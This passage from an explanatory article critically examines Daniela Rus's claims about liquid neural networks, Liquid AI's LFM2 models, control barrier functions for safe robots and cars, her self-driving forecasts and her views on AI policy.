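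Later work has extended the approach without settling that question. In *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, Quach, Chahine and colleagues trained liquid controllers on a realistic simulation of indoor flight, then used them to fly a real drone outdoors from one target to the next. Rus, Hasani and Chahine all took part, so this is an advance by the same group and not an independent test.

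### Can people see why it steers?

The lane-keeping team argued that people could understand their controller, and cited attention maps as part of their evidence. These maps highlight the parts of a camera image to which a network responds most strongly. Hasani said in IST Austria's announcement that the network focused on the kerbside and the horizon, which is roughly where a careful driver would look.

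Such a map can show that a system has detected the right object without showing why it acts as it does. In the drone experiment, Chahine and colleagues made their maps from the image network, before the signal reached the part that steers the drone. In some flights the LSTM's image network clearly picked out the chair, yet the drone flew away from it or towards a decoy.

The better evidence concerns the controller's 19 neurons. The lane-keeping team plotted each neuron's activity against the steering angle, and Hasani said that they could identify the role of every neuron in any driving decision. An engineer can inspect all 19, which is impossible in a large network. But their inputs are 32 numbers from the image network, and an engineer who knows how the controller uses a number still can't tell what in the scene produced it. If the image network mistook a shadow for a kerb, the controller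 might steer the car off the road even though its response to the input was understandable.

### Does it keep learning?

Rus told NOVA that most AI models are "frozen after training", while liquid networks "continue to learn after training" and adapt to what they see. The equation supports her claim that they adapt, but not that they continue to learn. When the input changes, f changes, which alters the state x and the speed of response. But Hasani and colleagues give separate procedures for training the network and running it, and only training changes τ, A and the weights inside f.

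A liquid network's state changes with its input while its weights stay fixed, a bit like a pupil that widens in the dark without learning anything. If an engineer resets the state, the network will respond to the same scene exactly as it did before. This doesn't set liquid networks apart, because an LSTM's state also changes with its input, and a transformer can use new information in its prompt without changing its weights. MIT EECS's *Drones navigate unseen environments with liquid neural networks* comes closer to the truth in saying that they "can continuously adapt to new data inputs". Fixed weights also have an advantage, because the network that engineers test is the same one that later drives the car.

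### The energy figure

Rus also told NOVA that liquid networks are 100 to 1,000 times more energy-efficient than traditional models. She didn't say which models she meant or what task they were doing.

The liquid unit itself cannot explain such a gap. Hasani and colleagues judged that a fully connected liquid network would have the same computational complexity as an LSTM with the same number of units. *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition* (2026) also reports that the closed-form version needs about as much computation as a standard LSTM. The 20-fold speedup is relative to earlier liquid networks, so it doesn't show an advantage over other researchers' networks.

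Any large saving must therefore come from using fewer units and connections. Synced reported that the lane-keeping controller was 970 times sparser than the LSTM controller and 241 times sparser than another recurrent controller. These ratios fall within Rus's range and may be the source of her figure. However, they compare connections, not energy use, and they omit the image network, which still has to process every frame. Even the 63-fold reduction in the size of the whole system is only a rough guide to energy use, because a convolutional network uses each parameter many times on a single image.

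A model small enough to run on a phone may well use hundreds of times less energy than a giant one in a data centre, whether or not it is liquid.

### What Liquid AI sells

Rus and her collaborators turned this research into a company, Liquid AI, in 2023. Rus told NOVA that people download its models about a million times a week. In November 2025 the company announced a multiyear agreement to power search on Shopify, the online shopping platform, and in April 2026 it announced a deal to put its models in some Mercedes-Benz cars, according to TIME. Drivers can talk to the Mercedes system, asking it to lower the windows or suggest a route. Rus described self-driving as a possible later stage of the partnership, so the deal is not yet a commercial use of the lane-keeping research.

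The models have also moved away from that research. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models that run directly on a device, without a connection to a data centre. To choose a design, the engineers ran candidates on a Samsung phone and a laptop processor, discarded those that were too slow or used too much memory, and compared the rest on more than 50 tests of quality. Closed-form liquid units were among the candidates, but the released models do not use them.

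The search repeatedly favoured a simpler mixture. Most layers are short convolutions, which combine each token (a word or piece of a word) with its close neighbours, using gates that depend on the input. The other layers use attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, which lets a model draw on any earlier part of the text. The 1.2-billion-parameter version has ten convolution layers and six attention layers. More elaborate components did not improve overall quality and usually made the models slower or increased their memory use.

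LFM2 resembles liquid networks in its gates, but it lacks their differential equation, adjustable time constant and loops. Rus told NOVA that loops matter because they allow a network to learn from the past, and she criticised transformers as "purely feed-forward". LFM2's layers are feed-forward too. A survey, *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), calls the models "liquid-inspired", and the technical report supports no stronger claim. The company had good reason to put liquid units in its language models, but its own search led it to leave them out.

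LFM2 is still efficient. On a Samsung Galaxy S25, after a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, the 1.2-billion-parameter model generated about 70 tokens a second, compared with 68 for Google's Gemma 3 1B, 55 for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and 40 for Alibaba's somewhat larger Qwen3 1.7B. With a prompt four times as long, Gemma was faster, at 67 tokens a second to LFM2's 56. These are Liquid's own measurements, and its headline claim is that LFM2 is up to twice as fast as similar-sized models. That is a useful gain on a phone, but it doesn't show how much energy the model uses, and it is far short of a factor of 100.

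The LFM2 models also lack the small controller's transparency. Even the smallest has 350 million parameters, over 4,600 times as many as the entire lane-keeping system, so nobody could explain its answers by plotting its units one at a time.

### Have transformers reached their limits?

Rus's case for alternatives also depends on her prediction that transformers, which have no physics built in, will hit a ceiling. She told NOVA that the field had not reached it yet, but that recent data formed an S-curve, with models still improving but more slowly than a year or two earlier.

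Size alone brings diminishing returns. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that making a language model ten times larger reduced its average prediction error by only about 16%, even with ample data and computing. Progress continued, partly because developers also improved training methods and data. Rus's claim is therefore reasonable if she means that each increase in a model's size helps less, but it doesn't follow that AI as a whole is slowing down.

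Measures of what models can do had shown no such slowdown by early 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks. They then estimated the task length at which models failed half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The trend is little evidence about physical skills, where Rus's argument is strongest, and it ends before the data she had in mind in 2026. But AI's disproofs of the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures that year give little sign that the technology is levelling off.

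Prices have also fallen quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was dropping between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions had fallen about 40-fold a year. These figures measure price rather than energy, but they show how quickly an advantage over "traditional models" can go out of date.

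The argument about physics also applies to Rus's own products. Liquid AI trained LFM2 on at least 10 trillion tokens, and nothing in the design of the model's layers represents force or motion. If statistical learning has a limit, it applies to Liquid AI's language models too.

Her case for on-device models is stronger, and it doesn't depend on liquid units or a ceiling. A model on a phone can keep personal data private, work without a signal and cost less to run. In a car, it can respond without waiting for a distant server. In her interview with Automated, Rus compared the present to the age of mainframes. She hopes small models will spread access to AI as the personal computer spread access to computing. Epoch AI's figures support that hope, since tasks that once required an expensive model keep getting cheaper.

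But Rus expects large models to remain in use alongside small ones. She told Automated that she believes in a "hybrid future", because a larger model can hold more information and some problems need it, and she told NOVA that data centres are "still needed". The largest models are also the least understood, and they are the systems in her nightmare of unexplainable AI. A transparent controller in a car does not make them easier to understand.

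## How would she keep machines safe, by engineering and by law?

Rus thinks some of the dangers of AI have technical solutions and others don't. She told NOVA that engineers should build guardrails into a machine from the start, that everyone should learn roughly what the technology can and cannot do, and that "societal compacts and laws" should deal with the dangers that engineers can't fix. When her group began researching self-driving cars in 2015, it first held a meeting called "Autonomous Cars: What Can Go Wrong?" Engineers, philosophers, ethicists and science fiction writers listed the ways a car run by AI might hurt someone, so that her team would know which guardrails to build.

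Education helps most against fraud, because a person who knows that software can fake a face is harder to deceive. It does little to protect a pedestrian from a driverless car, so the safety of physical AI depends mostly on engineering and law. Rus has been far more precise about the engineering than about the law.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a mathematical condition on a machine's commands that keeps the machine inside a defined set of safe states, provided its model of the world is right. Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada applied the idea to cruise control in 2014, and Rus's group later combined it with neural networks.

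Engineers first express safety as a number h, which they calculate from the machine's state x (its position, speed and so on). The state is safe if h(x) ≥ 0. Each command must then satisfy

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The condition lets h fall no faster than α times its current value. This limit shrinks as h approaches zero, so a machine that starts in a safe state stays in one.

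Suppose a vehicle must stop 5 metres short of an obstacle at distance d, and a computer sets its speed v directly. Then h = d − 5. Driving towards the obstacle reduces h at the rate v, so dh/dt = −v, and the condition becomes v ≤ α(d − 5). If α is 0.5 per second, the speed limit is 10 metres per second at a distance of 25 metres, and 2 metres per second at 9 metres. If a neural network outputs a speed of 12 metres per second at 25 metres, the filter reduces it to 10, but it would not change an output of 7.

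Real cars are harder to control because they can't change speed instantly. Rus's colleagues point out that an engine responds inaccurately when a controller commands a sudden jump in speed. They therefore apply the condition twice, first to h and then to the speed limit, which produces a limit on acceleration. In the example, with the same α both times, the acceleration must be no more than 0.25(d − 5) − v. At a distance of 25 metres and a speed of 10 metres per second, this limit is −5, so the car must brake at 5 metres per second squared or more.

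Tyres can brake that hard on a dry road. On ice they might manage only 1 metre per second squared, and the car would need 50 metres to stop when it has only 20. The mathematics is still correct, but no physically possible command satisfies it. A controller that accounted for the ice would have slowed the car much earlier.

### BarrierNet and the camera

Choosing α is difficult. With α at 0.1, the first vehicle would have to slow to 2 metres per second while still 25 metres from the obstacle, which is too cautious to be useful. With a large α, it brakes late and hard. *BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021), which Rus co-wrote, describes a neural network that adjusts α according to sensor data. The network's last layer, also called BarrierNet, takes the command produced by the earlier layers and finds the closest one that satisfies the barrier conditions. The layer is differentiable,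 so ordinary training can work out how a small change in the network's settings would alter the final command. The researchers proved that the machine stays safe as long as the learned settings remain positive and change without sudden jumps.

Rus and her colleagues tested BarrierNet in a simulation of cars merging from two roads, where each car had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the one in front. Ordinary networks sometimes got too close. All ten trained versions of BarrierNet kept the gap when the driving examples they learned from left some extra room. When BarrierNet learned from a controller that drove exactly at the limit, the gap could dip slightly below 1.8 seconds, because the computer checks the condition at intervals and the car moves between checks.

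In that test the program received the positions and speeds of the other cars, which a car on a real road has to work out for itself. In *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2022), Xiao, Wang and colleagues gave BarrierNet only a front camera. They recorded about two hours of driving, used a simulator to turn it into about 400,000 training images, and had the system steer around obstacles in simulation. It crashed in 53% of runs without the barrier, 28% with it, and 3% when the researchers also supplied the obstacles' true positions.

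The barrier therefore prevented nearly half of the crashes, and perfect information would have prevented about nine-tenths of those that remained. The system did especially badly when it misjudged how far to the left or right the obstacle was, because the car then avoided the wrong patch of road. The abstract nevertheless calls the models "safety guaranteed", but that holds only if the camera's estimates and the model of the car are accurate.

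The team also drove a full-sized Lexus on a snowy test road, where the tyres slipped and sunlight on the ice made the road's edges hard to see. The barrier helped the car stay on the road in sharp turns and leave more room around obstacles. But nearly all the obstacles were virtual, and a computer added them to the camera's view. The researchers also compared individual drives and did not measure a crash rate.

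Better sensors could close much of the gap between 28% and 3%. Rus told Automated that the navigation algorithms she wrote as a graduate student failed because they relied on sonar, which is very noisy. Algorithms that had never worked "all of a sudden" did when laser scanners arrived.

### Softer robots and larger models

According to *ABNet* (Xiao, Wang and Rus, 2024), a later paper from her group, existing barrier methods were also hard to train, did not scale to larger models and gave unstable commands when sensor readings were noisy. The paper proposes running several BarrierNets side by side and averaging their commands. One might watch the left edge of the lane and another the right. If each command is safe, so is any weighted average of them, because the barrier condition they satisfy is linear in the command. In a simulated test with noisy inputs, the acceleration commands from 100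 combined BarrierNets varied about a quarter as much as those from one.

The same mathematics can limit how hard a robot presses. *Contact-Aware Safety in Soft Robots Using High-Order Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (Wong, Stölzle and colleagues, 2025) defines h as the maximum permitted contact force minus the actual force. The maximum can come from an international standard for robots that work beside people, which sets a different threshold for each part of the body. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, a soft arm that had to avoid all contact got stuck, and one with no limits pressed dangerously hard. An arm with a force limit could lean on its surroundings and finish the task.

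Rus said the team behind this work wanted to keep the robot flexible while "mathematically guaranteeing it won't exceed safe force limits", according to MIT MechE's *New control system teaches soft robots the art of staying safe*. So far the guarantee applies to a two-dimensional simulation in which the controller knows where every obstacle is, and not to a three-dimensional, moving obstacle such as a nurse's arm.

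In 2026 she co-wrote work on a different hazard, a robot that starts to break down. MIT News' *A neural blueprint for human-like intelligence in soft robots* describes a controller with two sets of connections, one fixed by training and one that keeps changing while the arm moves. Unlike the liquid networks, it continues to learn after training, and a built-in measure of stability restrains the changes. On two physical arms, the controller remained stable even when up to half of the actuators, the parts that produce movement, had failed. That is impressive, but a stable arm can still press against a person, so it would need a force limit as well.

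Barrier methods are also spreading to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. *VLSA* (2025) adds a safety layer to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and words into movements. A filter that overrides such a model can push the robot into positions its training never covered, so *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) proposes more varied demonstrations for robots that will run with filters.

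### The Italian shoes

All these guarantees cover only the dangers that somebody has thought to write down. The humanoid that Rus asked to water her friend was ready to soak his expensive shoes. A barrier function could have stopped the robot from hitting him, and a force limit could have stopped it from bruising him, but neither would have stopped it from pouring water on him. Engineers could add a rule against watering people, but they would then need another rule for laptops and an exception for someone whose clothes are on fire.

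*Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) suggests getting around this by letting a model that processes both images and language adjust the barrier as the robot moves. Such a model might account for people's dislike of wet shoes. But the barrier would then be only as reliable as the model's reading of the scene, and unreliable readings caused most of BarrierNet's crashes.

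### Her forecasts about cars and humanoids

In 2017 Rus predicted that self-driving technology would "significantly reduce road fatalities through safe driving before the end of the decade". That did not happen by 2020. American road deaths rose from about 37,000 in 2017 to about 39,000 in 2020, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened its fully driverless taxis to the general public only in October 2020, and only in part of the Phoenix area. Even if she meant by 2027, robotaxis cover far too few of the three trillion miles driven in America each year to change the national death toll.

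Better evidence now supports the idea behind the forecast. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported that, over the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than estimated for human drivers in the same cities. The study was Waymo's own, and the cars drove in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, where it hardly ever snows. The figures also can't settle the question of deaths, which was the subject of Rus's prediction. Roughly 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so average human drivers would have had less than one fatal crash over the same distance. Rus was wrong about the date, but she may well be right that the technology saves lives.

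She is more careful now, and in May 2026 she told Automated that self-driving still had "a long way to go". Waymo offered no rides in Boston, she said, because sensors work badly in snow and rain and because Boston's drivers don't follow the rules. Her colleagues at MIT have a radar that might solve the snow problem. It scans through the road to identify the texture of the soil beneath, but no commercial car uses it yet.

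Her example of success is the Port of Singapore, where Venti Technologies, a company she co-founded, runs 40-foot self-driving trucks. By May 2026 they had worked around the clock for more than a year, and by August they had moved over 200,000 containers, according to TIME. She told NOVA that using such trucks off public roads is "completely safe", because they move slowly through simple places that engineers have mapped in detail. Those are good reasons to expect few accidents, but the trucks share the port with human drivers, and the container count shows that they are useful, not how often they hit anything. Her own group's research on barriers would not support calling any vehicle "completely safe".

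She has been cautious about humanoids for longer. "We are not ready for prime time with humanoids just yet", she said in May 2026, warning that it is easy to make a delightful video of one but hard to make it work reliably. She was impressed when humanoids ran a half-marathon in China faster than people, but pointed out that the course was smooth and free of obstacles, so the robots only had to repeat the same step.

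Housework is much harder, partly because video doesn't show how much force to use. A film of someone pulling a suitcase looks much the same on a hill as on a flat floor, though the hill takes far more force. Her laboratory therefore records people's muscle activity, gaze and touch as they work in a kitchen, and trains robots on the results. Her 2017 forecast that robots would struggle with unpredictable movement and fine motor skills has held up much better than the one about road deaths.

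### Guiding AI without slowing it

In Geneva in July 2025, Rus called her approach to policy "AI stewardship". She defined it as a commitment to steering AI so that it benefits people and the planet, according to the transcript in Digital Watch. She said stewardship has to protect privacy, make systems transparent and treat people fairly while supporting innovation. She acknowledged that these goals conflict, but didn't say which should take priority. She also didn't name a law that she wanted, a body to enforce it, or a level of risk at which a company would have to stop. The moderator cut her off to welcome the president of Estonia, so she may have had more to say.

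Others at MIT have been more specific. In a policy brief the university published in November 2023, Dan Huttenlocher, Asu Ozdaglar and David Goldston argued that existing laws regulating an activity, such as practising medicine, should apply in the same way when an AI system does it. The agencies that already oversee each field would do most of the enforcement.

Rus has good reason to refuse to slow things down. If driverless cars are as safe as Waymo's figures suggest, each year of delay means injuries that the cars would have prevented. Safety methods also come out of the same research as the machines. Nobody could have discovered how much BarrierNet depends on its camera without building a self-driving system and watching it crash in simulation. Rus made a similar argument in Geneva, citing liquid networks as an example of how investing in innovation leads to "better, safer AI".

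But guidance sometimes has to slow things down. If a company wanted to sell a car that crashed in 28% of its simulated tests, a sensible regulator would tell it to wait. Rus's own projects work within such limits. Her swallowable robot needs approval before anyone tries it in a living body, and Venti keeps its trucks off public roads. She could reply that these limits restrict the use of a technology but not research on it. Restricting only use works well for trucks but less well for a powerful AI model, because thieves can copy the model before its makers have decided whether it is safe to release.

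Rus believes AI is outpacing the rules. She rejects slowing AI down, so governments would have to move faster, but her proposals are vaguest about how they could do that.

Her engineering could help fill the gap. A law might require manufacturers to publish crash rates that they measured with the machine's own sensors, as her colleagues did in 2022. It might also ban a vehicle from driving in snow until it had passed tests in snow. Such rules would slow some companies down, but the companies would know exactly what they had to improve.

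### Work with the military

Rus is the MIT director of the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator, a research partnership between the university and the US Department of the Air Force, according to the BBVA Foundation. The accelerator helped pay for the 2022 driving experiments, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. Her aviation work includes an AI copilot that helps identify risks in the air. She has also served on the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside experts who advise the Pentagon on technology, though membership doesn't show which of its recommendations she supported.

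She didn't discuss weapons in Geneva, and it would be wrong to guess her views from her posts. But her technical methods are limited here, because a barrier function restricts how a machine moves, whatever its owner uses it for. The same filter would keep an ambulance or an armed vehicle from hitting a wall. Compacts and laws would have to settle which machines may carry weapons and who must approve an attack, and she has yet to spell those out.
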